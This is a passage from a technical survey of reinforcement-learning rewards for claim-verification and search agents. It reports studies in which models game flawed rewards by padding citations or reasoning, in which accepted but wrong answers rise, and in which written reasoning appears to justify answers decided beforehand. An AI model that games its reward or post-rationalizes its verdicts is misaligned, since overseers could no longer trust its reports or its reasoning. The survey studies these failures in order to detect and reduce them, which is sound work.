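A different problem arises when the judge and the policy have learned the same things. Suppose both have memorized that Hugh Dancy is English, and the policy supports this claim by citing a page that says only that he is an actor. The judge may rely on its memory and accept the citation. If both have learned the same falsehood, the judge may also approve a wrong statement. DecomposeRL's coverage term is particularly vulnerable to shared errors because its judge gives a verdict without seeing the document and comes from the same model family as the policy. In Zhang, Fan and colleagues' experiments,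 the same model wrote the policy's practice examples and served as the judge, but the list of gold facts limits how much shared errors can affect the coverage score.

DecomposeRL goes furthest in this direction when it trains on claims without gold labels. It drops the verdict term and gives the coverage point to rollouts that agree with the majority of their group. If six of eight rollouts make the same mistake, those six earn the point instead of the two correct ones. Average accuracy on the nine related benchmarks was 84.6% with gold labels for only 10% of claims, 86.3% with all the labels, and 83.7% for the untrained model. The majority was presumably right on most of the unlabeled claims, but this reward cannot correct an error that the policy makes consistently.

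## An experiment in which the true reasons can be computed

Researchers rarely have a perfect judge for comparison, so they struggle to tell what a policy learns from a judge's mistakes. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using small rule systems instead of open text. Models explain the decisions of these systems, which are of the kind that allow or block an AI agent's actions. A program can try every possible input to such a system and work out exactly which facts determined a decision. The team trained models on flawed rewards and used an exact reward, based on these facts, to measure what each model had learned.

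### Minimal sufficient reasons

Each rule system receives ten facts about a request, such as the tool, the destination and the user's role, which can combine in 124,416 ways. It checks its rules in order and applies the first one that matches. Suppose a system has three rules:

1. Block the request if it sends credentials to a public address.
2. Block the request if the user is an intern with a prior violation.
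3. Otherwise, allow it.

An intern with a prior violation tries to email credentials to a public address, and the system blocks the request. A set of facts is sufficient if fixing those facts guarantees the same decision, whatever the other facts are. "Credentials" and "public address" are sufficient together but not separately, so they form a minimal sufficient reason. "Intern" and "prior violation" form another. The remaining six facts, including the tool, are irrelevant.

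The exact reward combines two quantities. Precision, $P$, is the share of cited facts that belong to any minimal sufficient reason. Recall, $R$, is the share of a reason that the explanation covers, taken for whichever reason it covers best. One complete reason is therefore enough, just as the FEVER score accepts any one complete set of evidence. The reward is

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

with deductions for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

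The model receives the rules, the request and the rule system's decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining that decision. A high score means that the explanation names facts that determined the rule system's decision, whereas evidence faithfulness concerns what the model's own verdict depended on. The closest equivalent to this task in claim verification is choosing citations for a verdict that someone else has supplied.

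### Flawed rewards and selection error

The team built seven flawed versions of the reward. The outcome-only version checks whether the explanation states the right decision. The sufficiency version fixes the cited facts and measures how often the decision stays the same when the other facts vary. The recall-only version omits precision. Another version adds random errors to the list of cited facts, one treats related facts as interchangeable, and one uses an outdated system with one rule missing. In the last version, a model judge (Claude Haiku) identifies which facts the explanation cites, whereas the exact reward uses a simple program to do this.

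The table shows scores for four explanations of the blocked email, all of which state the right decision. The sufficiency scores are calculated assuming that each of the four relevant facts has two possible values.

| Facts cited | Precision | Recall | Exact reward | Sufficiency | Recall only | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials, public address | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
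| Credentials | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| All ten facts | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tool, permission scope | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Citing all ten facts earns full marks for sufficiency and for recall, because extra facts can't make a complete reason incomplete.

Arunkumar and colleagues measure such failures by selection error, the chance that a reward gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. The four explanations form six pairs. Sufficiency wrongly ranks the padded explanation above the one that cites only credentials, and it ties the padded explanation with the best one, so its selection error is 1.5/6, or 0.25. The recall-only reward has the same selection error. The outcome-only reward ties every pair, so its selection error is 0.50.

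The team measured selection error before training, using explanations written to cite known facts in 60 cases. The outcome-only reward had an error of 0.504, no better than chance. The error was 0.208 for sufficiency and 0.132 for recall alone. The team also recorded whether each reward scored explanations too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic).

### What training did

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model first trained to imitate a teacher model's explanations. Reinforcement learning then ran for 150 steps, with eight explanations per step and advantages computed within the group, as in GRPO. The team tested each model on 96 decisions by four rule systems not seen in training. Before reinforcement learning, the average true score, measured by the exact reward, was 0.731.

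The selection errors in the table below come from a second audit, which used the training rule systems and also covered the judge. "Facts cited" compares the first and last 20 training steps. "Steps without signal" are those in which all eight explanations received the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them. Where there were two runs, the table gives both.

| Training reward | Selection error | True score after training | Facts cited | Steps without signal |
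|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838; 0.905 | 5.3 → 3.9; 4.0 → 3.8 | 11; 24 |
| Model judge | 0.090 | 0.865 | 5.3 → 4.2 | 26 |
| Outdated rules | 0.066 | 0.875; 0.840 | 5.0 → 3.3; 4.1 → 4.5 | 16; 4 |
| Random errors, 15% per fact | 0.192 | 0.678; 0.648 | 5.8 → 4.3; 3.9 → 4.5 | 0; 0 |
| Outcome only | 0.453 | 0.714 | 6.2 → 4.6 | 137 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | 0.692 | 6.1 → 7.4 | 75 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | 0.667; 0.639 | 6.0 → 7.5; 5.1 → 8.6 | 68; 51 |

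The sufficiency reward taught the model to pad its evidence with extra facts. In the first run, the model's sufficiency score on the test decisions reached 0.940 while its true score fell to 0.667. Rewarding recall alone had the same effect, with recall at 0.974 and a true score of 0.692. Only these two rewards raised the number of cited facts above its initial range. The explanations still became shorter, so a check on length would have missed the padding.

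One padded explanation from the end of training attributes a block to eight facts: an intern with no authentication, read-only scope and two prior violations emailed personal data and credentials to a public web domain. Only three of these facts mattered, though the explanation reads like a careful account. Its sufficiency score was therefore 1.00 and its true score 0.55.

The outcome-only reward failed in a different way. Almost every explanation stated the right decision from the start, so 137 of the 150 steps gave no signal. The final true score of 0.714 is within the margin of error of the starting score.

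The model trained with the judge scored 0.865, about as high as those trained with the exact reward. This result offers only limited support for model judges, because the judge only had to identify which facts an explanation mentioned. A program with the rules built in then determined which of those facts mattered. The judges in search-agent training have to decide whether a web page supports a statement, which is much harder.

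Outdated rules did little harm, even though they made the reward score good explanations far too low. GRPO compares explanations with each other, so training can still work when every score is wrong, as long as the ranking is nearly right.

### What the replications confirmed

Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the true score after training with the exact reward minus the true score after training with a flawed one. They fitted a formula to the 13 runs with flawed rewards:

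$$\text{damage}\approx\beta\,s\,u$$

Here $s$ is selection error and $u$ is the share of steps with a signal. The slope $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic rewards and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For example, the recall-only run and the run with 15% random error had nearly the same selection error and did similar total damage, but the recall-only run did it in half as many effective steps.

The team then repeated the experiment with different training software, two models (Qwen3-4B and Phi-3.5-mini) and several technical settings. In all ten comparisons, the sufficiency reward again led to a lower true score than the exact reward, and models trained on it cited more facts. The difference in true score exceeded two standard errors in seven comparisons. Rewarding recall alone did more damage than rewarding sufficiency, 0.122 against 0.083 in the matching run. The corresponding damage from 15% random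 error was only 0.018, which is clearer evidence than the original runs gave that optimistic errors are worse than random ones.

The damage from sufficiency was smaller in the replications, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. For the first replication, the formula predicted damage of 0.311, but the team observed 0.084. They ruled out three technical explanations and did not find the cause.

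The two damage figures differ partly because damage includes improvement that the model missed. In the original runs, the exact reward raised the true score to an average of 0.871. In a replication that trained the same number of weights, it raised the score to only 0.797, so there was less improvement to miss. This lower score accounts for roughly half of the gap between the two figures, and the rest comes from a higher final score under the sufficiency reward.

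Selection error is therefore useful for spotting a dangerous reward before training, but not for predicting how much harm the reward will do. The experiments used only small models, since an attempt to train one with 8 billion parameters ran out of memory. In the original experiment, the outcome-only, recall-only and judge results each come from a single run. The program computes the reasons exactly, but it uses fixed word patterns to find the facts in an explanation. The team checked this pattern matching with another model but not with people.

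### Acceptance and correctness

Whether errors in the reward mislead a policy depends on whether the policy can learn to trigger them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) covers the simple case, in which a reward of 0 or 1 is wrong at a fixed rate. If 10% of wrong answers get a reward of 1 and 20% of right answers get 0, a right answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7, so training is slower, but it still favors right answers.

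Errors that follow a pattern can do more harm. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can check every answer, and deliberately added errors to the reward. When the reward rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as with an accurate reward. When it accepted answers that were merely close, it was soon accepting nearly every answer, and the models stopped improving. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy collapsed, and the models wrote Python-like code followed by a made-up output. The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes, since a reward that rarely erred at the start could still cause a collapse.

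Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, describe how this happens by tracking acceptance and correctness separately. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the reward accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the reward accepts every correct answer, the share of correct answers is $p(1-q)$. Correctness falls while acceptance rises when

$$p\,\dot q>(1-q)\,\dot p$$

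where the dots denote rates of change. The left side is the correctness lost as errors make up more of the accepted answers, and the right side is the correctness gained from higher acceptance. Suppose acceptance rises from 70% to 80%. If the share of errors among accepted answers rises from 30% to 35%, correctness improves from 49% to 52%. If it rises to 40%, correctness falls to 48%, although the reward has improved by exactly as much.

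The experiment used Qwen2-0.5B, which had to convert six digits into a 12-digit answer. The reward checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which those two digits were right and at least one other digit was wrong, and the model had earlier seen demonstrations of copying the hint. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the share of answers the reward accepted had risen from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were fully correct had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%. The setup made cheating easy, so the result shows how far acceptance and correctness can diverge but not how often they do in practice.

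Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record is not, in general, enough to detect the problem. Suppose the same model is trained with the same reward in two worlds, one where every accepted answer is right and another where some are wrong. Because the reward treats the answers identically, every score and every update is the same in both worlds. No method can tell the worlds apart from this record without some information about the task.

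As a remedy, they audit some of the accepted answers for correctness and adjust each update so that any errors they find become less likely. When they audited a quarter of accepted answers, about 72 per run, correctness reached 95.2%.

### From rule systems to claims

The padding result is the most likely to carry over, because any reward for sufficiency or recall alone permits padding, with or without rules. The sufficiency measure is already used for claims. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), whose benchmark includes FEVER claims, proposed testing how well a model's prediction holds up when the model sees only the selected text, and how much its confidence drops when that text is removed. Selecting the entire document would do well on both tests.

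Padding has also appeared in training on open text with a method other than GRPO. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, trained a model to cite sentences from long documents, using a reward that combines similar tests. For each statement, they sampled up to ten sets of citations and trained the model to prefer the set with the highest reward over its original one. The preferred sets tended to be slightly longer, and the model learned to cite more. Its average citation grew from 83.5 to 152.9 tokens, while precision on one set of questions fell from 77.9% to 62.9%. They then added random nearby sentences to the rejected citations so that length no longer distinguished the better set. Citations then averaged 105.7 tokens, and precision rose to 82.3%.

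Adding precision to the reward discourages padding, but a model that pads can still get a high combined score. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on five real access-control policies that none had seen in training. The model trained on sufficiency cited nearly every fact, with a recall of 0.965 and a precision of 0.702. Its average $F_1$ of 0.779 was the highest of the six models, although the differences were within the margin of error. These policies have at most ten facts each, so citing all of them lowers precision only a little. A claim verifier that retrieves only a few passages is in a similar position, so its precision is worth reporting separately.

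The outcome-only result applies only partly to claim verification. The models in this experiment were told the decision, but claim verifiers often get the verdict wrong. A verdict reward therefore still gives them a training signal, as it did for OpenFC, except on claims where every rollout gives the same verdict.

The exact reward has no counterpart for open text. The nearest equivalent of a minimal sufficient reason is the minimal evidence group. *Minimal Evidence Group Identification for Claim Verification* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a smallest set of passages that fully supports a claim without redundancy. No program can try every possible state of the world to check whether a passage settles a claim, so the paper uses a language model to judge whether each set is sufficient. On scientific claims, the model's first choice exactly matched an annotated group in 59.1%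 of cases. That comparison is uncertain, because annotators rarely find every valid group and tend to include more passages than necessary.

Such gaps also violate Moya and colleagues' assumption that the reward accepts every correct answer. In the arithmetic experiments, wrongly rejecting correct answers only delayed learning, because the models could write the same answer in another format. A policy whose valid evidence is missing from the gold set has a harder task, because it has to find the annotators' passage instead.

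The argument about training records applies to post-rationalization, which can earn the same reward as real use of the evidence. Audits could supply the missing information, but they would be harder than checking a 12-digit answer against the correct one, because finding out what a verdict depended on requires information about how the model reached it.

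## Reading the reasoning traces of trained search agents

A search agent writes some reasoning before each search and more after the results arrive. Researchers call the full record of a rollout a trace. Reading traces can reveal problems that a reward computed from the final answer misses, such as an agent that searches and then ignores the results. The agents in the studies below answer questions rather than issue verdicts on claims, but they search and reason in much the same way as Veri-R1's policies.

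### Three checks on a trace

*Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents VERITAS, a method for auditing and training search agents with three checks. The paper describes all three as measures of faithfulness, but each check compares one written part of the trace with another, so none shows whether the answer depended on the evidence.

| Check | What it compares | Main scoring method |
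|---|---|---|
| Search | A search query with the reasoning just before it | A language model trained to detect entailment decides whether the query follows |
| Use | A passage of reasoning with the search results just before it | A model judge answers yes or no |
| Answer | The final answer with the last passage of reasoning | A program looks for the answer's wording in the reasoning |

The scoring method matters most for the answer check, where Xu, Wu and colleagues tried both the word search and the entailment model. For Search-R1 on HotpotQA, whose questions each need several facts from Wikipedia, the two methods agreed on only 68.0% of answers. The word search passed 77.4% and the entailment model 46.1%. The team chose the word search after finding that the entailment model often rejected short answers that did fit the reasoning.

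Only the use check has been compared with human labels. One of the paper's authors labelled 100 examples, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the judge in the audit, agreed with 87 of the labels. Calling such a large model throughout training would be slow and expensive, so the team trained a smaller reward model on about 24,000 judgments by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The reward model agreed with 91 of the human labels and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 85, but 100 examples are too few to show that the reward model is better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

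The judge's instructions are also looser than the definition of the check. The definition requires the reasoning to be a valid summary of the results or a valid deduction from them, but the instructions require only that it "considers" them. In one trace, the question was what title Louisa Goldman's husband held. The search returned a biography of the banker Walter Sachs, which names his parents as Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman. The agent discussed the biography, wrote that it contained nothing about her husband, and later answered "partner", which was her son's position according to the biography. Xu, Wu and colleagues present this as a failure of the use check, but the agent did consider the results and misread them.

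The answer check would need a different scoring method for claim verification, because the word "supported" could appear in reasoning that concludes the opposite, while a name like "Wilhelm Röntgen" seldom appears by accident. The search agents cite nothing, so the use check covers everything they retrieved. An audit of a claim verifier would have to test the cited passages separately, as CaRR's judge does.

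### Agents trained on correct answers

The team audited published versions of Search-R1 and two similar agents, ReSearch and DeSA. It describes all three as trained on answer correctness. The table gives the HotpotQA results, as percentages, for the versions with about 7 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the search and use checks.

| Agent | Correct answers | Search check | Use check | Answer check |
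|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.3 | 81.7 | 56.4 | 77.4 |
| ReSearch | 40.6 | 80.8 | 58.6 | 91.2 |
| DeSA | 42.4 | 25.6 | 16.0 | 48.5 |
| Search-R1 with a format reward | 43.6 | 82.7 | 23.6 | 12.2 |

Search-R1 used the retrieved information faithfully in 56.4% of cases, as measured by the use check. DeSA did so in 16.0%, although it answered almost as many questions correctly. Accuracy is therefore a poor indicator of whether the trace is faithful. Xu, Wu and colleagues conclude that all the agents did well on the search check, but DeSA's score of 25.6% on HotpotQA contradicts this.

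An agent can score low on the use check even if it used a result, because it may act on the result without writing anything about it. The audit also has no untrained model for comparison, so it cannot show that training on answers made the traces worse.

Two other experiments suggest that rewarding a model for its answers can make its reasoning less faithful to the source text. In the benchmark study *GRACE*, a model with 1.7 billion parameters gave better answers after training on an answer score alone, but the faithfulness of its reasoning steps to the supplied text fell from 67.7 to 63.6. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through GRPO training with a reward for correct answers. Its answers became more faithful to the supplied document, but its reasoning became less faithful.

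### A format reward and empty reasoning

The last row of the audit shows a much larger failure, in a version of Search-R1 from Jin, Yoon and colleagues' *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025). The search engine runs only if the agent puts its queries between special markers, so they added a reward for correct formatting. For the 7-billion-parameter model, a right answer earned 1 in the correct format and 0.6 otherwise, while a wrong answer earned 0.4 in the correct format and 0 otherwise. The program checked that the markers were in place but did not check the text between them.

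The format reward can help a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions. With GRPO, it raised the base model's average accuracy from 35.0% to 42.0%. Both audited versions of Search-R1 used a different algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which estimates expected rewards with a second model instead of comparing rollouts in a group. When Xu, Wu and colleagues tested both agents on seven sets of questions, average accuracy barely differed, at 43.1% without the format reward and 43.6% with it, but the average score on the answer check was 80.8% without it and 15.0% with it.

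In the traces, the agent often responded to search results by writing one sentence restating what it was looking for, then searching again. It tended to continue until it reached the search limit and had to answer. In one case, its last reasoning was that it needed to find out who got the first Nobel Prize in Physics. It then immediately answered Wilhelm Röntgen, which is correct, but nothing in its reasoning led to that answer.

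The agent may have answered from memory, or it may have taken Röntgen's name from the search results without writing it down. The trace no longer helps a reader tell which. The reward formula doesn't fully explain why the agent writes so little. A one-sentence passage earns the full format reward, but the original Search-R1 reward didn't depend on the content of the reasoning either, and that agent wrote more. The comparison rests on one trained agent of each kind, so another run with the format reward might have turned out differently.

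### The VERITAS reward

Xu, Wu and colleagues then added the checks to the reward. In its complete form it is

$$R=c+0.05\,u+0.02\,a$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $u$ is the reward model's score on the use check, and $a$ is the score on the answer check. They left out the search check, mainly because Search-R1 already did well on it. The weights are small because accuracy fell when either exceeded 0.05. During the first pass through the training data only $c$ counted, and the other two weights then rose gradually over half a pass.

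The table shows averages over the seven sets of questions, in per cent. Every agent started from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training reward | Correct answers | Search check | Use check | Answer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only (Search-R1) | 43.1 | 84.6 | 60.8 | 80.8 |
| Answer and format | 43.6 | 76.4 | 36.3 | 15.0 |
| Answer and use check | 44.7 | 84.2 | 69.7 | 86.9 |
| Answer and answer check | 43.9 | 86.0 | 65.2 | 86.5 |
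| Answer and both checks | 44.5 | 85.6 | 69.3 | 87.0 |
| Answer and use check, from the first step | 43.3 | – | 76.6 | – |

Rewarding the use check without the answer check gave the best accuracy. The gain of 1.6 points is small but fairly credible, since accuracy rose on all seven sets and three repeat runs scored between 44.2% and 44.6%. The average gives Bamboogle, with 125 questions, as much weight as PopQA, with 14,267. If every question counted equally, the gain would be about 1.1 points.

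Xu, Wu and colleagues attribute the better answers to more faithful reasoning, but the two did not improve on the same datasets. Accuracy rose most on 2WikiMultiHopQA, from 38.1% to 42.3%, while the use score there hardly changed (34.9% to 35.4%). On Natural Questions, the use score rose from 76.2% to 93.3%, but accuracy rose by only 0.4 points. The extra reward may have improved the agent in some way that the use check doesn't capture.

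The rise in the use score is uncertain because the same reward model provided both the training signal and the final scores. In the earlier audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the reward model both scored Search-R1, and their agreement rates imply that the reward model accepted about a fifth of the passages that Claude rejected. An agent could raise its score by writing more such passages. The human labels can't rule this out, since they cover only traces from before VERITAS training.

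### Was the early reward hacked?

When the team rewarded the use check from the first step, the use score reached 76.6%, but accuracy was 43.3%, 1.4 points lower than with the delayed reward. Xu, Wu and colleagues call this reward hacking. They argue that the early reward made the agent optimize the faithfulness score before it had explored different ways of reasoning. As evidence, they report that the agent's outputs varied less during training and stayed closer to the starting model's.

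Lower accuracy is weak evidence of hacking. The agent still answered slightly more questions correctly than Search-R1, and its use score was almost 16 points higher. A designer who wants both accurate answers and readable reasoning might reasonably choose it over the agent with the delayed reward, which would make the result a trade-off.

Even the trade-off is doubtful. More than half of the 1.4-point accuracy gap comes from Bamboogle, where the two agents differ by seven questions. Counting every question equally would shrink the gap to about 0.1 points, given the dataset sizes that the team lists. The trade-off is also inconsistent across datasets. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the early reward raised the use score from 35.4% to 59.5% without lowering accuracy. On MuSiQue, whose questions need two to four steps, the use score rose by 12.9 points and accuracy dropped by 3.2 points. The team reports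 repeat runs only for the delayed version, so chance could account for much of the difference.

In Skalse and colleagues' account, reward hacking occurs only when the true objective gets worse as the proxy improves. Here, the agent would have learned to write reasoning that the reward model accepts without making better use of the search results. This may have happened, but accuracy scores aren't enough to tell. Someone would have to read the traces from the end of training, or at least score them with a different judge.

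### Rewards for single reasoning steps

Nie and colleagues did find hacking of this kind. Their method is one of two named FaithRL that appeared in February 2026, both of which score the reasoning step by step. The models receive the documents and do not search. In Nie and colleagues' version, a small checking model classifies each sentence of reasoning as faithful or unfaithful to the document. If the final answer is right, faithful sentences get 1 and unfaithful ones get −1. If the answer is wrong, all the reasoning gets −1.

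The models learned to pad their reasoning, instead of their citations, with sentences that were true but contributed nothing, because each one earned the reward for a faithful step. The team then added a penalty for sentences that repeatedly resemble the same earlier sentence, and another for repeated phrases.

When the checker finds an unfaithful sentence, the method also cuts the reasoning off just before that sentence and has the model continue again from there, so that training can compare two continuations of the same beginning. This comparison seems to matter more than the sentence rewards. Averaged over five sets of questions, a judge found 66.2% of the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers faithful to the document. The full method raised this to 79.8%, and the method without the second continuation raised it to 67.2%.

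The reasoning improved too. Among correct answers to questions about news articles, the share of unfaithful sentences fell from 21.0% to 7.5%. This result is more convincing than VERITAS's use score because the judge, Qwen3-32B, did not also supply the reward.

The other FaithRL comes from Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, who leave the reward to the final answer and use the steps to decide where the credit goes. Suppose the starting model answers a share $x_0$ of questions correctly and gives a wrong answer to a share $y_0$. The reward is then

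$$R=\begin{cases}+y_0 & \text{for a correct answer}\\ 0 & \text{for "I don't know" when the documents contain the answer}\\ -x_0 & \text{for a wrong answer}\end{cases}$$

"I don't know" counts as correct when a necessary document is missing. On MuSiQue, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started with 59.2% correct and 16.3% wrong. With those values, guessing on an answerable question has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the guess is more than 78% likely to be right. The threshold would be lower for a model that was often wrong at the start, so the reward adapts to the model's ability.

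A verifier then compares each step with annotated evidence, such as the statements that Freddie Mercury wrote a certain song and that he died in 1991. Training reinforces only the supported steps when a rollout's advantage is positive, and penalizes only the unsupported steps when it is negative. If a rollout with an advantage of +0.58 has three supported steps and one unsupported step, the three get +0.58 and the other gets 0. In a failed rollout with an advantage of −1.73, a supported step gets 0, so training doesn't penalize a sound step for a later mistake.

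During training, the share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, while ordinary GRPO produced no meaningful improvement. The table shows what each part contributed to the answers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over three sets of questions.

| Training | Correct (%) | Wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 16.2 |
| GRPO | 82.8 | 14.4 |
| GRPO with the new reward | 79.8 | 8.8 |
| GRPO with step credit | 77.8 | 12.0 |
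| Both (FaithRL) | 82.4 | 7.3 |

Most of the drop in wrong answers came from the new reward, which penalizes guessing. Step credit alone reduced correct answers by five points, but combined with the new reward it recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. With a Llama model of similar size, the full method raised correct answers from 80.7% to 84.3% and reduced wrong answers from 16.1% to 9.8%.

The rise to 82.5% is on a measure that the training rewarded, so it overstates how far the skill transfers. On two sets of mathematics problems, where a language model compared each sentence with a reference solution, the score improved by 6.5 points. The method also assumes that each question has one correct chain of evidence. Claims often have several, so a verifier trained this way could lose credit for a valid step that the annotators did not record.

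### Answers settled before the reasoning

A trace can pass all these checks even if the model had decided on its answer before writing the trace. A policy that post-rationalizes its verdict on the Claire Danes claim can still write that it needs to find out whom she married, search, summarize the two sentences correctly and conclude that the claim is supported. Step credit would not expose the problem, because a fact the policy remembers matches the annotated evidence as well as one it has just read. Rewarding consistent traces could train a policy to post-rationalize more convincingly.

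Experiments on models' internal states show that this is a realistic possibility. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The classifier could predict whether the model would call a tool, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. Altering the activations to push the decision the other way changed the model's behavior in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision. A search is a tool call, so a query may fit the reasoning before it because the model wrote that reasoning to suit a decision it had already made.

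A model can also settle on an answer before it reasons. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could predict a model's final answer from its activations before the reasoning began. Shifting the activations along the classifier's direction changed the answer far more than equally large shifts in other directions. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes cases in which the reasoning is often sound and takes account of the premises, but the model has already committed to an answer that doesn't take the reasoning into account.

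These results do not show how often trained search agents behave this way. An early leaning can be predictable and still change. The wide range in the tool experiment suggests that some decisions are much firmer than others. A model that has never encountered a fact can settle on it before searching only by guessing.

Reading the trace is not enough to determine whether the evidence made a difference, which requires changing what the model can see or compute. *Search-G1* (2026) uses such interventions to estimate separately whether the policy could have answered without searching and whether its answer relied on what it retrieved. Both estimates matter for training, because rewarding reliance alone can favor searches that the policy did not need.

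## Tests that withhold, remove or swap the evidence

To test whether verdicts depend on evidence, researchers have withheld all the evidence, removed the passages a model cited, and replaced passages with others that support a different verdict. Most of these tests supply the evidence in the prompt, where it is easier to control than in a live search, so they apply only indirectly to trained search agents.

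### Verdicts without evidence

The verdicts on some claims can be predicted from their wording alone. Classifiers given only the claim, without evidence, reached about 62% accuracy on FEVER, where giving every claim the same verdict scores 33%. The alterations that FEVER's annotators made can leave traces, such as a negation. On FEVEROUS, a claim-only classifier reached 58%, barely above the 56% scored by always giving the most common verdict.

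Language models can also draw on memory. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) tested this on nine sets of claims in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*. Their main measure, ROC-AUC, is the percentage chance that a method rates a random false claim as more likely to be false than a random true one, so guessing scores 50. The table shows four of the sets and the average over all nine.

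| Claims | Llama 3.1 8B, no search | Llama 3.1 8B, with search | GPT-4.1, no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which country a city is in | 98.6 | 98.4 | 99.5 |
| People and things of varying fame | 72.8 | 72.8 | 84.7 |
| AVeriTeC | 62.9 | 74.4 | 76.7 |
| Fact-checked claims in 25 languages | 51.9 | 73.3 | 62.8 |
| Average of all nine sets | 74.7 | 77.7 | 84.0 |

Giving Llama five Google results per claim improved its average by only 3 points, and GPT-4.1 did better from memory than Llama did with search. Search helped mainly on the real-world claims. On AVeriTeC, it raised Llama's score by 11.5 points, but GPT-4.1 scored higher without it. That dataset appeared in 2023, so GPT-4.1's training data may have included the fact-checkers' own articles. The scores show how often a model could post-rationalize successfully, but they don't measure how often it actually does so.

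Smaller models are less confident without retrieved evidence. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B for verdicts on the 500 AVeriTeC development claims using only its own knowledge. It answered "not enough evidence" for 47% of them. Their version of HerO, a fact-checking system also compared with ProFact, used the same model with retrieved evidence and gave that verdict for 2.4%.

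When Llama answered "supported" or "refuted" from memory, it often disagreed with HerO. Their agreement rates imply that 146 of these 232 verdicts matched HerO's, or 63%. Some of those matches are coincidence, because HerO answered "refuted" for two thirds of all claims. On these claims, then, retrieved evidence or HerO's way of processing it clearly affected a small model's verdicts.

### Different search results, similar totals

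Bakke and Heggelund's second experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. HerO first has a language model write an imaginary fact-checking article, then searches for real text similar to it. Bakke and Heggelund ran the system with articles written to support each claim, to refute it, or to give both sides.

The article's stance changed which documents the system retrieved. Only 42% of the documents retrieved with either the supporting or the refuting version were retrieved with both. Yet the mix of verdicts hardly changed. Supporting articles moved a net 20 claims (4%) from "refuted" to "supported", and the other two versions shifted no category by more than 0.8 points.

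This could mean that the verdicts came from memory, but Bakke and Heggelund suggest other explanations. Different documents may have contained the same facts, or the model may have relied on a few key passages that every version found. The totals would also stay stable if the model generally tended to answer "refuted."

Totals can also stay stable while individual verdicts change. One claim linked the politician Matt Gaetz to a company that paid $75 million for hospice fraud. The system answered "conflicting evidence" after the supporting article, "refuted" after the refuting and balanced ones, and "not enough evidence" in its original form. If the verdicts on other claims changed in the opposite directions, the changes would cancel out in the totals. Counting the claims whose verdicts changed would be more informative.

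### Removing the cited sentences, round by round

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, track each claim individually and control which evidence they remove. They give the model a claim and a set of numbered sentences, and instruct it to judge the claim strictly by those sentences. The model returns a verdict and the numbers of the sentences that justify it. They then delete the cited sentences and ask again, continuing for four rounds in all.

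In one example, a model labels the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London "supported" and cites the sentence containing that information. When that sentence is removed, the model should answer "not enough information" (NEI), but it still answers "supported" and cites an unrelated sentence.

Let $a_0$ be the share of verdicts that match the gold label at the start and $a_r$ the share that still match it after round $r$. The test produces three scores, all of which should be high:

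$$\text{IS}=1-\frac{a_1}{a_0},\qquad \text{ER}=1-\frac{a_4}{a_0},\qquad \text{IO}=1-\frac{a_1+a_2+a_3+a_4}{4}$$

Immediate sensitivity (IS) is the share of the original accuracy lost after one deletion, and ER is the share lost after the last round. Ideal offset (IO) averages over all the rounds. If accuracy falls from 80% to 40%, 20%, 10% and 10%, IS is 0.50, ER is 0.875 and IO is 0.80.

The table converts the first two scores into the share of the original accuracy that remained, so lower is better for both. "Standard fine-tuning" trains Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce the gold label and gold evidence. REAL is the training method Deng and colleagues propose. All figures are percentages.

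| Model | FEVER accuracy at the start | Remaining after one round | Remaining after four | SciFact: remaining after one round | Remaining after four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2 | 45.1 | 21.8 | 37.2 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8 | 24.9 | 1.7 | 23.7 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.2 | 33.1 | 4.6 | 26.4 | 0.2 |
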